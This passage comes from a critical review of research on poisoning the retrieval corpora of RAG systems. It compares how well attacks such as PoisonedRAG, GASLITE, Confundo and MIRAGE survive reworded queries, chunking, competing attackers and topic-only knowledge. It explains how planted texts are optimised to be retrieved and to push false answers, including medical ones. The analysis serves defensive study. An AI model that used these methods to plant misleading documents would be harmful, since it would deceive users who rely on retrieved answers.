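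The result does show that plausible medical targets are easy to write. An attacker can ask a language model for thousands of medical questions and build a document for each. The danger depends on how often real users ask one of those questions, or one close enough to retrieve the document, which the 92% figure does not measure.

The results also give reason to doubt that the synthetic questions resemble the real ones closely enough. With the same retriever and corpus, the attack succeeded on 61% to 66% of the real MedMCQA questions, depending on the appended text, and its success rate on the synthetic questions was at least 26 points higher. A sample of 100 questions leaves a margin of error of about five points, so chance can't explain the gap. GPT-4 may have written longer or more complete questions than the examiners did, or questions that PubMed covers less well.

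For a direct test, the researchers could build documents from the synthetic questions and then search with real MedMCQA questions they had held out. They could then measure the success rate separately for real questions that share a meaning, a question template or only a topic with a synthetic one.

### The published version

The figures above come from a revised version of the paper dated May 2025. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Its abstract there reports the same 225 combinations and mentions no new test of wording. Xian and colleagues say in the abstract that any user can retrieve the poisoned documents "as long as attacker-specified queries are used". This claim is much narrower than the one about similar meanings or structures, and the exact-question results support it well.

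*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in July 2026, criticises most previous medical studies for unrealistically assuming that attackers know what users will ask.

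## The view that published success rates depend on exact wording

Most published success rates come from tests in which the user types the exact question that the attacker prepared for and the system stores the planted text in one piece. Sceptics argue that real systems often meet neither condition, so the published rates exaggerate the danger. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present the most direct evidence for this view in *Confundo*. They reran four older attacks in a system less favourable to the attacker and found that rewording the questions reduced the attacks' success by about half. Two of these attacks, PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, had lost little success when their own designers tested them with paraphrased questions.

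### Older attacks in a less convenient system

RAG systems usually cut long documents into chunks and index each chunk separately. Hu and colleagues used chunks of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and passed the three best chunks to the language model. They chose both settings because they gave the most accurate answers on a validation set. The attacker had one poison text per question, hidden inside a longer, harmless document. A chunk boundary could therefore split the poison text into two fragments, each a weaker match for the question.

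The retriever was bge-small, a compact embedding model, and most of the questions were about the Harry Potter novels. Besides PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, the researchers tested PR-Attack and Joint-GCG, which tune the planted text for retrieval and for its effect on the answer at the same time.

The older attacks did poorly even when the user typed the expected question. AuthChain, the best of them, had an attack success rate of only 54% with Llama 3 8B. When the researchers reworded the questions, the paper reports an additional "40–50% drop" for the older attacks.

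This phrase could mean percentage points or a share of each attack's earlier success. On the first reading, AuthChain's success rate fell from 54% to between 4% and 14%, and the weaker attacks fell to almost nothing. On the second, AuthChain's rate fell to between 27% and 32%. The second reading is more likely because, according to the paper's introduction, slight rephrasing can reduce an attack's effectiveness by up to half. Even on that reading, AuthChain lost 22 to 27 percentage points, compared with at most six in its designers' own test.

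Hu and colleagues may have tested PoisonedRAG without one of its components. The attack normally puts a copy of the question before a false passage, but their printed sample contains only the passage. They also remark that PoisonedRAG, unlike most of the other attacks, doesn't repeat the question. In Zou and colleagues' own control, the black-box version did much worse without that copy on two of their three collections. If Hu and colleagues left it out, its absence partly explains the low score. This problem doesn't affect the other three attacks.

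### An attack trained on several wordings

Confundo is also the name of an attack that Hu and colleagues designed to avoid these losses. They trained a small language model to write poison texts and scored each draft in a simulated RAG system. Part of the score is an average over several paraphrases of the target question, so a draft that works fairly well for all of them scores higher than one that works perfectly for one and badly for the rest. The training also rewards texts that still work after a random cut, to prepare them for chunking.

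In the same system, Confundo reached 88% with the original questions and 81% with reworded ones, a drop of 7 percentage points (the paper writes "7%"). The MIRAGE attack, which its designers also tuned against many versions of a query, had a similarly small drop. Its attack success rate fell from 78.3% to 75.1% when Chen and colleagues reworded BioASQ questions, although these figures leave out any loss in retrieval.

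Some attacks are therefore sensitive to wording, but an attacker can largely remove this weakness by preparing for several wordings. Older published success rates may be too high for reworded questions, as the sceptics argue, but RAG operators can't rely on users' varied phrasing for protection.

It is less clear how much of Confundo's advantage comes from the paraphrases. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues removed what they call pipeline optimisation, which seems to cover both the paraphrases and the random cuts. With Llama 3 8B, the ASR fell from 88% to 59%, close to AuthChain's 54%, while the retrieval success rate fell only from 100% to 91%. Training with only the paraphrases, or only the cuts, would show which matters more.

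The comparison also favoured Confundo because bge-small, the retriever in the main tests, was one of the three embedding models used in its training. This probably made little difference, since the system retrieved Confundo's texts almost every time even with retrievers not used in training.

Hu and colleagues also tested the trained model on new questions. On NewsQA, a collection of questions about news articles, it reached 83% on questions from its training and 74% on others. A model trained only on Harry Potter questions reached 78% on the same unseen NewsQA questions. The researchers conclude that the attack works "without prior knowledge of target questions", but this is true only of the training. The attacker still has to give the trained model each target question before it can write the poison text. The result shows that an attacker can reuse the model on new questions without retraining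 it, but it doesn't show that a finished poison text works on questions nobody anticipated.

### Paraphrases and competing attackers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the MIRAGE researchers, share the sceptics' premise. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, they call it "overly restrictive" to assume that an attacker knows the user's exact query. Their benchmark, PoisonArena, also tests attackers who target a set of questions with the same meaning.

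The researchers took 100 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each. They used five of the paraphrases to build the planted documents and kept the other five for testing. Each attacker planted five documents per question, and Contriever passed the top five texts to Llama 3 8B. The researchers tested each attack alone and then against rivals promoting different false answers to the same question.

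| Attack | Alone, exact wording | Alone, held-out paraphrases | With rivals, exact wording | With rivals, held-out paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 81% | 58% | 50% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 87% | 12% | 7% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 73% | 8% | 12% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 42% | 11% | 8% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 33% | 6% | 4% |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 24% | 1% | 0% |
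| GARAG | 7% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

For a lone attacker, the success rates of the three strongest attacks changed by six points or less. Differences this small mean little, because the automatic scoring differed from a human check by up to six points on the same collection. The weaker attacks lost a larger share of their success: 15% for AdvDecoding, 20% for CorpusPoison and a third for ContentPoison, although the ContentPoison figure comes from only 20 questions. For AdvDecoding and CorpusPoison, the share of planted texts among the top five hardly changed, so their losses arose after retrieval, when the model wrote its answer.

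These results don't show how well a document built for one wording works on another. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the documents from five paraphrases, so the attackers had already prepared for some variety in wording, much as in Confundo's training. Rebuilding can itself have large effects. When the system retrieved ten texts instead of five, white-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 54% of the exact questions and 81% of the held-out paraphrases, with almost the same number of planted texts retrieved. New wording alone is unlikely to help an attacker that much, so the rebuilt documents were probably more persuasive.

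Competing attackers lowered success rates far more than rewording did. White-box PoisonedRAG's success rate on exact questions fell from 84% to 12% once other attackers had also planted documents for those questions. The attacks were competing for places in the top five results, and GASLITE took nearly all of them whenever it was included. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a lone attacker's success rate as an upper limit. They expect competition on questions that matter to several groups, such as those about vaccine side effects.

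Competition also changed the ranking of the attacks. In each round, two to seven attackers targeted the same question. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors, which gives each attack a strength θ. The probability that attack A beats attack B is e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)).

White-box PoisonedRAG would win 58% of its contests against the black-box version with exact wording (strengths of 0.11 and −0.23), but 40% with paraphrases (−0.15 and 0.24). Yet when there was only one attacker, white-box PoisonedRAG had the highest success rate of all seven attacks on paraphrases. An attack's success on paraphrases when used alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against rivals.

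### Why the paraphrase tests disagree

The table compares the main tests on text. All figures are attack success rates except those of Xian and colleagues, who measured only retrieval. The range for AuthChain in the Confundo experiments assumes that the "40–50% drop" is relative. A dash marks a detail missing from the description of the test.

| Test | Planted texts per question | Chunking | Retriever | k | Questions | Source of paraphrases | Original → reworded |
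|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, black-box PoisonedRAG | 5 | None | Contriever | 5 | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO | GPT-4 | 91–99% → 79–93% |
| *One Shot Dominance*, AuthChain | 1 | None | Contriever | 5 | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO | — | 78–87% → 76–89% |
| Gadey and colleagues, CodePoisonRAG | 1 | None | Retriever plus a rescoring model | 3 | 85 programming tasks | — | 93% → 92% |
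| Xian and colleagues | 1 | None | MedCPT, SPECTER, Contriever | 2 | Three medical sets | GPT-4 | 91% → 85% |
| Chen and colleagues, black-box PoisonedRAG in PoisonArena | 5, rebuilt from paraphrases | None | Contriever | 5 | Natural Questions | GPT-4o | 74% → 73% |
| Hu and colleagues, AuthChain | 1 | 128 tokens | bge-small | 3 | Harry Potter | — | 54% → 27–32% |
| Hu and colleagues, Confundo | 1 | 128 tokens | bge-small | 3 | Harry Potter | — | 88% → 81% |

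The number of planted texts explains much of PoisonedRAG's low starting point in the Confundo experiments. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. Increasing the number of planted passages from one to five raised the number of endorsements from 42 to 59 out of 100 on Natural Questions and from 35 to 77 on HotpotQA. In the AuthChain experiments, a single PoisonedRAG document succeeded 45% to 62% of the time with Llama 3 8B. A low score for one PoisonedRAG text is therefore normal, even without chunking or rewording.

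But the number of texts can't explain why AuthChain lost so much when the questions changed, because its designers also planted only one text. The answering model can't explain it either, because both teams used Llama 3 8B. The designers found that rewording the questions changed AuthChain's ASR from 85% to 86% on HotpotQA, from 79% to 76% on MS MARCO and from 76% to 73% on Natural Questions, while Hu and colleagues found that it fell by 22 to 27 points.

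Chunking is a more plausible cause. The AuthChain texts in the Confundo experiments averaged 115 words, or about 143 tokens by Hu and colleagues' word-to-token ratio. That is too long for a 128-token chunk, so the system must have split most of them. Confundo's texts averaged 31 words, and a text that short would stay whole about 70% of the time if its position were random.

*One Shot Dominance* also reports how well each part of an AuthChain text, the evidence for the false answer and the signs of authority, works alone. With Llama 3 8B and exact wording, the full text succeeded 80% of the time on average over the three collections, the evidence part 65% and the authority part 67%. A chunk boundary won't usually fall exactly between the two parts, but these figures suggest that splitting the text could account for a good part of AuthChain's low starting point.

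Chunking could also make rewording more harmful to an attack. If a fragment only just reaches the top three, any drop in rank when the question changes removes it, while a complete text may rank first by a wide margin. Hu and colleagues varied the chunk size and found that some of the older attacks improved with larger chunks, but they don't report how chunk size changed the loss from rewording.

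A small k probably contributes less. Retrieving three texts instead of five leaves fewer places for a planted text, but all of CodePoisonRAG's samples stayed in the top three after rewording, and most of the poisoned documents in the medical study stayed in the top two. A small k might still matter when combined with chunking, again because it leaves less margin.

The question sets differ in how close genuine texts come to outscoring the planted one. One of the Harry Potter questions is about which house now has the Quaffle, a ball used in the wizards' sport Quidditch. It names no match or player, and the novels describe several matches, so many genuine chunks probably score almost as well as the planted text. Questions in Natural Questions more often name a particular film, person or product. A paraphrase usually keeps that name, which helps the planted text still outscore unrelated passages.

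The paraphrases may also differ. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to vary each question as much as possible, while Hu and colleagues describe even "slight rephrasing" as harmful. The published results don't measure the two sets of paraphrases on a common scale, so readers can't tell whether the Confundo test used harder ones. The retriever wasn't controlled either, since none of the other tests in the table used bge-small.

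Large relative losses also occur outside the Confundo experiments. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a test of PoisonedRAG on a version of BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions. Paraphrasing lowered the ASR from 35% to 16% for the black-box attack and from 34% to 16% for the white-box attack. Each drop was more than half of the original rate but less than 20 percentage points.

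Part of this loss may come from the scoring. The ASR of the black-box attack fell by 19 points, but the share of correct answers rose by only 7, from 49% to 56%, so the share counted as neither correct nor the attacker's must have risen by 12. A reworded yes/no question might produce a longer reply that the scoring doesn't match to either answer. If so, some of the apparent protection is only a change in the form of the answer.

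Attacks that start with a low success rate often lose a larger share of it. This happened on BoolQ, with the weaker attacks in PoisonArena, and with the older attacks in the Confundo experiments. The medical results also fit, since the attack started lower on MMLU-Med than on MedQA and lost far more. This is probably because weak attacks have more cases near the borderline between success and failure. The pattern has exceptions, such as one combination in Edemacu and Shokri's caption attack that started at 50% and fell by only 1.5 points.

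None of these tests varies chunking and wording separately for the same attack. For AuthChain, that would take four runs that test whole and chunked texts with both original and reworded questions, using the same retriever, k, questions and paraphrases throughout. If rewording halved the success of chunked texts but did little harm to whole ones, the disagreement would come mainly from chunking. If it halved the success of both, the retriever, the question set or the paraphrases would be more likely causes. PoisonedRAG needs the same test with a single document that includes the copied question, because Zou and colleagues reworded questions only with five documents in the corpus.

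## The view that knowing the topic is enough

An attacker who wants to mislead people about a disease, a company or a politician can usually guess the topic of their questions, but not any particular question. On this view, knowing the topic is enough, because the attacker can collect or write sample questions on it and build documents to match them, and those documents will also be retrieved for other questions on the topic. Testing this requires held-out queries that ask for something different from the target queries, since paraphrases ask for the same facts.

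In the published tests, success depends on how broad the topic is and on whether the attacker can inspect the retriever. With white-box access, ten passages planted among millions can reach the top ten for most unseen questions on a narrow topic. If the questions can be about anything, even a hundred passages reach the top ten for only a small share of them with most retrievers. Without white-box access, attackers have succeeded mainly when they knew which fact the user would ask about.

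### Passages built from sample questions

The idea goes back to Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They sorted the training questions of Natural Questions into groups of similar questions and built one passage of 50 tokens for each group. A program started from a random passage and swapped tokens one at a time to raise the passage's average score over the n questions in its group:

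average score = (1/n) × [E(q₁) · E(d) + … + E(qₙ) · E(d)]

The program needs the retriever's parameters to choose good swaps, so the attack is white-box. Zhong and colleagues then added the passages to the corpus and searched with questions that the program had not used. They counted a search as a success for the attack if at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. HotFlip is the token-swapping method. The table gives the retrieval success rates on Natural Questions, with the original figure first and the reproduced figure second. Contriever-MS is Contriever with further training on MS MARCO, and the two versions of DPR differ only in their training data.

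| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% → 80.1% | 98.1% → 97.2% | 99.4% → 99.2% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% → 48.4% | 52.5% → 84.0% | 80.9% → 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% → 1.0% | 14.7% → 14.3% | 34.3% → 34.5% |
| DPR, several datasets | 0% → 0% | 10.6% → 7.0% | 28.3% → 24.4% |
| DPR, Natural Questions only | 0% → 0% | 3.8% → 1.3% | 18.8% → 7.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the main results hold up, and the original and reproduced figures are close for most retrievers. The large exception is Contriever-MS, where they suspect that the original 0.5% is a typing error. A single typing error can't be the whole explanation, because the reproduced figures are higher in all six Contriever-MS results, including 95.3% against the original 34.9% for 50 passages on MS MARCO.

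Another reason for caution about the MS MARCO figures is that the test may have used far fewer questions than the 6,980 listed in the paper. Li and colleagues ran the original code only once for each retriever with 50 passages, and all five of those rates correspond to a whole number of questions out of 43.

Both papers show that passages built from sample questions can be retrieved for unseen questions, but how often this happens varies widely. With Contriever, one passage was retrieved for about four in five questions, while with ANCE, an attack using 50 passages succeeded on about a third. Zhong and colleagues needed 500 passages to succeed on at least half of the Natural Questions test set with every retriever.

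Zhong and colleagues' most striking result, an attack that seems to need no knowledge of the topic, also depends on Contriever. They added 50 passages built from Natural Questions to other collections, where the passages reached the top 20 results for 94% of questions about finance, 97% of questions from the forum Quora and 90% of queries about COVID-19 research. They ran this test only with Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif later found to be abnormally easy to attack.

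Li and colleagues tested an attacker who knew what the corpus contained but nothing about the queries. Their program built passages using groups of documents from the corpus instead of sample questions. They planted passages amounting to 0.01% of each corpus, about one passage in a collection of arguments and about six in a collection on finance. At least one planted passage reached the top 20 for over 80% of questions with both versions of Contriever. The attack had little effect on either version of DPR or on Dragon+, a more recent retriever.

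Two other results limit what these attacks could do in practice. The passages work only on the retriever the attacker built them for. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% even between similar retrievers, and Li and colleagues also found almost no transfer. The passages are also mostly meaningless strings, so they can be retrieved but don't give the language model a false claim to repeat. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed conspiracy claim, the success rate with Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% for one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% for ten.

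### GASLITE on a single topic

Ben-Tov and Sharif designed GASLITE from the start to carry a message. Each passage opens with a fixed statement chosen by the attacker, followed by about 100 optimised tokens. The attack is white-box, like that of Zhong and colleagues. Their main tests cover the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, nine retrievers and all three of the knowledge levels they define.

In the "Knows All" setting, the attacker had the exact query and planted one passage. GASLITE's passage ranked first for all 50 queries with all nine retrievers. Appending the query to the attacker's statement put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever, while the statement alone never reached the top ten.

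The 96% figure is for Contriever, which Zou and colleagues also used in their main PoisonedRAG experiments. With seven of the other eight retrievers, copying the query worked at most 59% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable with PoisonedRAG's, because the statements here were unrelated to the queries, while PoisonedRAG's false passages answer the question. Still, results from Contriever alone probably overstate how well copying the question works with other retrievers.

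In the "Knows What" setting, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight nouns that occur fairly often in MS MARCO queries: Potter (as in Harry Potter), iPhone, vaccine, sandwich, flower, mortgage, Boston and golf. Each noun has between 116 and 494 queries. The attacker received half of each noun's queries, and the other half was held out. The planted statement was a negative opinion about the topic.

The table shows how often at least one passage reached the top ten. The last column is for "Knows (Almost) Nothing", where the queries can be about anything. MPNet appears twice because its two versions score documents differently.

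| Retriever | Exact query, copied into 1 passage | One topic, 1 GASLITE passage | One topic, 10 GASLITE passages | Any topic, 100 GASLITE passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Contriever-MS | 59% | 99% | 100% | 54% |
| Arctic | 90% | 51% | 79% | 19% |
| E5 | 59% | 43% | 70% | 10% |
| ANCE | 31% | 29% | 61% | 13% |
| MPNet, dot product | 45% | 25% | 56% | 6% |
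| GTR-T5 | 57% | 17% | 45% | 3% |
| MiniLM | 33% | 12% | 38% | 0.9% |
| MPNet, cosine | 33% | 5% | 27% | 0.5% |

With ten passages, about one in every 880,000 in the corpus, the attack succeeded on over half of the held-out queries for six of the nine retrievers, and on more than a quarter for the most resistant one. The passages ranked in the top 100 for nearly all queries on every retriever, which matters for systems that fetch a long list of candidates and then rescore it.

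Three newer retrievers were also vulnerable. Ten passages reached the top ten for 53% of held-out queries with GTE-ModernBERT, 43% with a small version of Qwen3-Embedding and 20% with Stella, which resisted the attack better than any of the original nine retrievers.

These rates would be weak evidence about topic-level knowledge if most of the held-out queries were rewordings of the attacker's samples, so Ben-Tov and Sharif compared each held-out query with the most similar query in the attacker's half. Few of these pairs were as close as true paraphrases, and overall they were only slightly closer than pairs drawn at random from MS MARCO's training and test queries.

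They also measured success on the 30% of held-out queries least like anything in the attacker's half. For iPhone, the attack succeeded on 57% of these queries, compared with 64% of all held-out queries. For mortgage, the rates were 59% and 72%. Since the full sets include these distant queries, the rates on the remaining 70% must have been about 67% for iPhone and 78% for mortgage. The attack therefore depends partly on resemblance to the samples, but it still succeeded on most of the queries that resembled them least. Ben-Tov and Sharif report this test for only two of the eight topics.

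The attacker may not need real queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 250 queries on each topic and built passages from those. They report that this attack "occasionally" matched the one built from real queries, and that the outcome depended heavily on the quality of the generated queries. This result is weaker support than the main results, and they also gave the model three example queries for each topic. An attacker could probably find or guess three typical queries about mortgages, so this advantage is small.

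"Topic" has a narrow meaning in these experiments. Ben-Tov and Sharif found the topics by looking for nouns in the queries, so queries on a topic share a word, and they told Claude to include that word in every query it wrote. Someone who asks how much a bank will lend for a first house is asking about mortgages without using the word, and the tests don't show whether a retrieval system would return the planted passages for that question. As with the paraphrase tests, much of the success may depend on a name or technical term that nearly every user types.

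### Whether topic knowledge helps without access to the retriever

GASLITE uses knowledge of both the topic and the retriever, and one comparison suggests that knowledge of the retriever matters a great deal. Ben-Tov and Sharif had Claude summarise the genuine passages that ranked first for the attacker's sample queries, then added each summary to the planted statement in place of the optimised tokens. This attacker knew half the queries and could see the top search results, but didn't use the retriever's parameters. With E5 as the retriever and ten planted passages, the passages with summaries reached the top ten for 2% of mortgage queries and 18% of Potter queries, compared with 72% and 81% for GASLITE.

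GASLITE's passages also transfer poorly to other retrievers, except between closely related ones such as Contriever and Contriever-MS. The attacker therefore has to know which retriever the system uses or guess a closely related one. This is sometimes easy because, for example, Open WebUI, a program for chatting with a language model about one's own documents, uses MiniLM by default, and anyone can download that model.

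Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked Open WebUI with the ten passages they had already built from MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter. They inserted the passages at random positions in the first of the seven novels and let Open WebUI split the text into chunks as usual. They then used GPT-4 to generate 20 questions about how the books portray Harry, such as whether he is egotistic.

| Planted in the novels | Reached the top three | Answer turned negative about Harry |
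|---|---|---|
| Nothing | — | 0% |
| The negative statement alone | 5% | 0% |
| Ten GASLITE passages | 65% | 35% |

This small test usefully complements the larger ones because the passages had to still work after chunking, compete with thousands of genuine passages about the same character and influence the answer. The MS MARCO queries were mostly about actors, films and publication dates, so the 20 questions also changed the subject within the topic. However, the questions suited the planted statement, which calls Harry self-absorbed. Even if the system retrieved such a statement, it would probably not change the answer to a question about who played a minor character.

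A second scenario is closer to what a dishonest marketer might try. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and had a language model write 150 questions that a phone shopper might ask. They used half to optimise ten passages and kept the rest for testing. They also added 200 passages promoting real brands, and some of these passages answered the questions directly. Ten copies of an ordinary advertisement for the invented brand never reached the top ten. The optimised passages reached it for 76% of the held-out questions, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone. One model wrote both halves of the question set, so real shoppers' questions might differ more from the attacker's samples.

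### Questions on any subject

In the "Knows (Almost) Nothing" setting, the attacker had 25,000 MS MARCO queries on all kinds of subjects, and the attack was tested on about 7,000 others. One planted passage reached the top ten for none of the test queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif write that 100 passages reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of queries on most models, but only four of the nine retrievers fall in that range. The two versions of Contriever are far above it, and GTR-T5, MiniLM and the cosine version of MPNet are below it. On five retrievers, the success rate of 100 passages built for any subject was at most a quarter of that of a single passage built for one topic.

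The attack worked better on Natural Questions, where 100 passages reached 45% of queries with E5 and 41% with ANCE, though still only 4% with MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference to the MS MARCO queries being harder to attack. The smaller corpus of Natural Questions may also have helped.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also simulated an attack whose embeddings exactly met GASLITE's goal, to find out whether a better optimiser would change the results. On MS MARCO, this raised the rate with 100 passages from 19% to 81% for Arctic and from 10% to 47% for E5. For MiniLM and the cosine version of MPNet, it stayed at about 1%. A better optimiser could therefore make the broad attack much more dangerous for some retrievers, but for others the attacker would need many more passages or a different method.

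Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report much higher rates in *UniC-RAG* for an attack on varied subjects. With 100 texts planted among millions, retrieval and attack success both exceeded 90% for sets of 500 to 2,000 questions. However, the attack was tested on the same questions used to build it. The program sorts those questions into groups of similar size and builds one text for each group. The result therefore belongs under "Knows All" in Ben-Tov and Sharif's scheme, even though the subjects vary.

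The UniC-RAG result shows that one text can work against about 20 known questions, so an attacker can cover a long list of predictable questions with far fewer texts than questions. Geng and colleagues also want their texts to work on paraphrases and on a separate set of unseen questions. That would be the relevant test here, but the 90% figure measures neither.

The aim of the attack also changes as the range of questions widens. Geng and colleagues want the same outcome for every question, such as a link to a malicious website or a refusal to answer, while GASLITE's passages carry one fixed opinion per topic. A short text that is retrieved for dozens of unrelated questions can't give a convincing wrong answer to each of them. An attacker who wants to spread a link or disable a system doesn't need to know the questions in detail, but one who wants doctors to prescribe the wrong drug for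 trigeminal neuralgia needs a document about that disease and its treatment.

### MIRAGE and its simulated searchers

The MIRAGE attack is designed to elicit false answers to specific questions without white-box access. A language model first lists the facts in a genuine document, such as a research abstract. The model then plays six kinds of searcher, based on a 1987 account of how people look for information: a novice, a learner, an explorer, a critic, an expert and an analyst. In each role, it writes three questions about a fact. For example, the novice asks for basic definitions and the analyst asks for exact figures.

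The attacker then has the model rewrite the document with false facts and work some of the questions into the text. A program revises the result over several rounds, using a substitute retriever and a substitute language model to estimate how well each version would do. The finished document reads like ordinary prose.

Chen and colleagues planted one such document at a time and searched with a real question from the dataset, one they had not used in the attack. They ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections: BioASQ (biomedical research), FinQA (company financial reports) and TiEBe (news events). The retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, passed five documents to GPT-4o mini.

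Chen and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker wanted to falsify a single fact, and the test question was about that fact. In the other, one planted document had to mislead users about facts throughout the source document. For comparison, they adapted older attacks and gave them the same generated questions. The table includes PoisonedRAG, which copied some of those questions into its document, and the token-swapping attack of Zhong and colleagues. "False answers" is the share of all test questions that received a false answer, counting questions for which retrieval failed.

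| Collection and target | MIRAGE: retrieved | MIRAGE: false answers | PoisonedRAG: retrieved | PoisonedRAG: false answers | Token swapping: retrieved | Token swapping: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, one fact | 75.7% | 59% | 69.6% | 39% | 66.0% | 25% |
| FinQA, one fact | 99.7% | 96% | 93.1% | 83% | 66.8% | 42% |
| TiEBe, one fact | 100% | 75% | 99.9% | 54% | 98.3% | 39% |
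| BioASQ, whole document | 40.2% | 19% | 32.2% | 9% | 48.9% | 7% |
| FinQA, whole document | 40.5% | 17% | 42.9% | 17% | 47.1% | 12% |
| TiEBe, whole document | 89.7% | 16% | 92.5% | 12% | 92.6% | 11% |

MIRAGE caused a false answer to 59% to 96% of held-out questions when the attacker knew which fact the question concerned, but to only 16% to 19% when the question could concern anything in the document. The rate fell steeply even though the attacker lost little knowledge, since a medical abstract is a much narrower topic than "vaccine" or "mortgage".

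The fall has more than one cause. On BioASQ and FinQA, retrieval dropped sharply, as one would expect if a document can't closely match questions about many different facts. On TiEBe, it dropped only to about 90%, probably because each news event has few other documents about it, and almost all the losses came after retrieval. This may be partly because the attack changes only some of a document's facts. For research papers, the instructions leave the background and methods unchanged, so a question about those parts can't get a false answer from the planted document.

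MIRAGE's advantage over PoisonedRAG also comes mainly from persuasion. When the target was one fact, copying a few guessed questions into a document achieved nearly the same retrieval rate as MIRAGE's much more elaborate procedure. When the target was a whole document, token swapping achieved a higher retrieval rate than MIRAGE on all three collections. On BioASQ with one fact as the target, adding the six kinds of searcher raised MIRAGE's retrieval rate from 74.2% to 80.3% but hardly changed how often the model adopted the claim. A final step then increased persuasion but lowered the retrieval rate somewhat.

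Unlike GASLITE's passages, MIRAGE's documents transfer well between systems. Documents built with an OpenAI retriever as the substitute reached the top five for 75.1% of questions on a system that used bge-m3, an unrelated retriever. A system that combined Qwen3-Embedding-8B with keyword matching retrieved the planted document for 73.8% of BioASQ questions, compared with 75.7% for embeddings alone. The documents probably transfer because all these retrievers respond to what a fluent text is about, whereas strings of optimised tokens exploit peculiarities of one model.

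### How much MIRAGE's attacker knows about the queries

Chen and colleagues call the attack query-agnostic, but in the version with one fact, the question-writing model receives both the source document and the correct answer to the test question, with instructions to write questions that lead to that answer. Most of its questions are therefore likely to be close to paraphrases of the real one. The 59% to 96% results support the view that an attacker can do without the exact words, but they don't show that knowing the topic is enough, because the attack also used knowledge of the query's meaning.

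The researchers' own check supports the same conclusion. They measured the average cosine similarity between each real BioASQ question and the questions generated for its trial, and compared it with the best match among the questions generated for other trials. The similarities were 0.82 and 0.43 with one fact as the target, and 0.69 and 0.45 with the whole document. These results support Chen and colleagues' claim that generated questions are a good substitute for real ones. But the higher value for one fact also shows how much the correct answer helps the attacker guess the question.

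The choice of source document also depends on knowing the question. BioASQ links each question to several documents, and Chen and colleagues kept the one whose embedding was most similar to the question. The attacker therefore starts from the document that best matches a question they aren't supposed to know. Someone attacking a real system would have to pick a document first and hope that users ask about it.

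Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by starting the attack from a paraphrase of the source document. On BioASQ, the share of all questions that got a false answer fell from 59% to 52% for one fact and from 19% to 17% for a whole document. The attacker evidently does not need the exact text, but a paraphrase contains the same facts, so the experiment did not reduce what the attacker knew about the subject. Starting from a different paper on the same disease would better test whether knowing the topic is enough.

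The corpora were also small. BioASQ had about 40,000 documents, TiEBe about 3,100 and FinQA about 2,100, compared with 8.8 million passages in the GASLITE tests. A planted document competes with far fewer others in a collection of 2,100 financial reports, which may partly explain the near-perfect retrieval on FinQA. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of correct documents for each BioASQ question from one to five, planted documents were retrieved less often, and the model adopted the false claim in 63% of successful retrievals, down from 78%. For a well-studied disease, PubMed may hold hundreds of abstracts with the correct answer.

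Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with web search on two false news pages, and it repeated false details from both. But they supplied each page's address as a candidate search result, so they tested whether the model would rely on the page, not whether a user's query would have found it.

The most realistic attacker is an outsider who can't inspect the retriever, knows only the topic and faces millions of genuine documents. Ben-Tov and Sharif's summary experiment and the MIRAGE results together cover this case poorly. Summaries scored 2% to 18% under these conditions. MIRAGE is a much stronger method, but Chen and colleagues haven't tried it on a corpus of that size. A whole-document attack on the full PubMed collection, tested with questions from doctors' actual searches, would show whether fluent text can make up for what the attacker doesn't know.

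The 2026 paper on poisoning medical image-and-text systems has good reason to reject the assumption that attackers know the queries, since a doctor's query may include a new patient's scan, which no attacker could have seen. An attack would have to work across many patients for a given condition or type of image. A proper test therefore requires held-out scans as well as held-out questions.

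## Why a reworded question can still retrieve the poisoned document

A reworded question still retrieves a poisoned document if that document outscores enough of the clean ones (those the attacker didn't plant). How often this happens depends on the attack, the retriever and the corpus, which helps explain why published tests disagree.

### The margin over clean documents

Write q′ for the reworded question, d for the poisoned document and c for the clean document that ranks k-th for q′. The poisoned document reaches the top-k if

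score(q′, d) > score(q′, c)

Ben-Tov and Sharif derive GASLITE's objective from the same condition. In the trigeminal neuralgia example, the margin, or the difference between the two scores, shrank from 0.22 to 0.03 because the planted page's score fell and the case report's rose slightly.

Other poisoned documents can also take up places in the top-k. When Sung and colleagues added documents for many target queries to the corpus at once, documents written for one query also entered the top-k for others.

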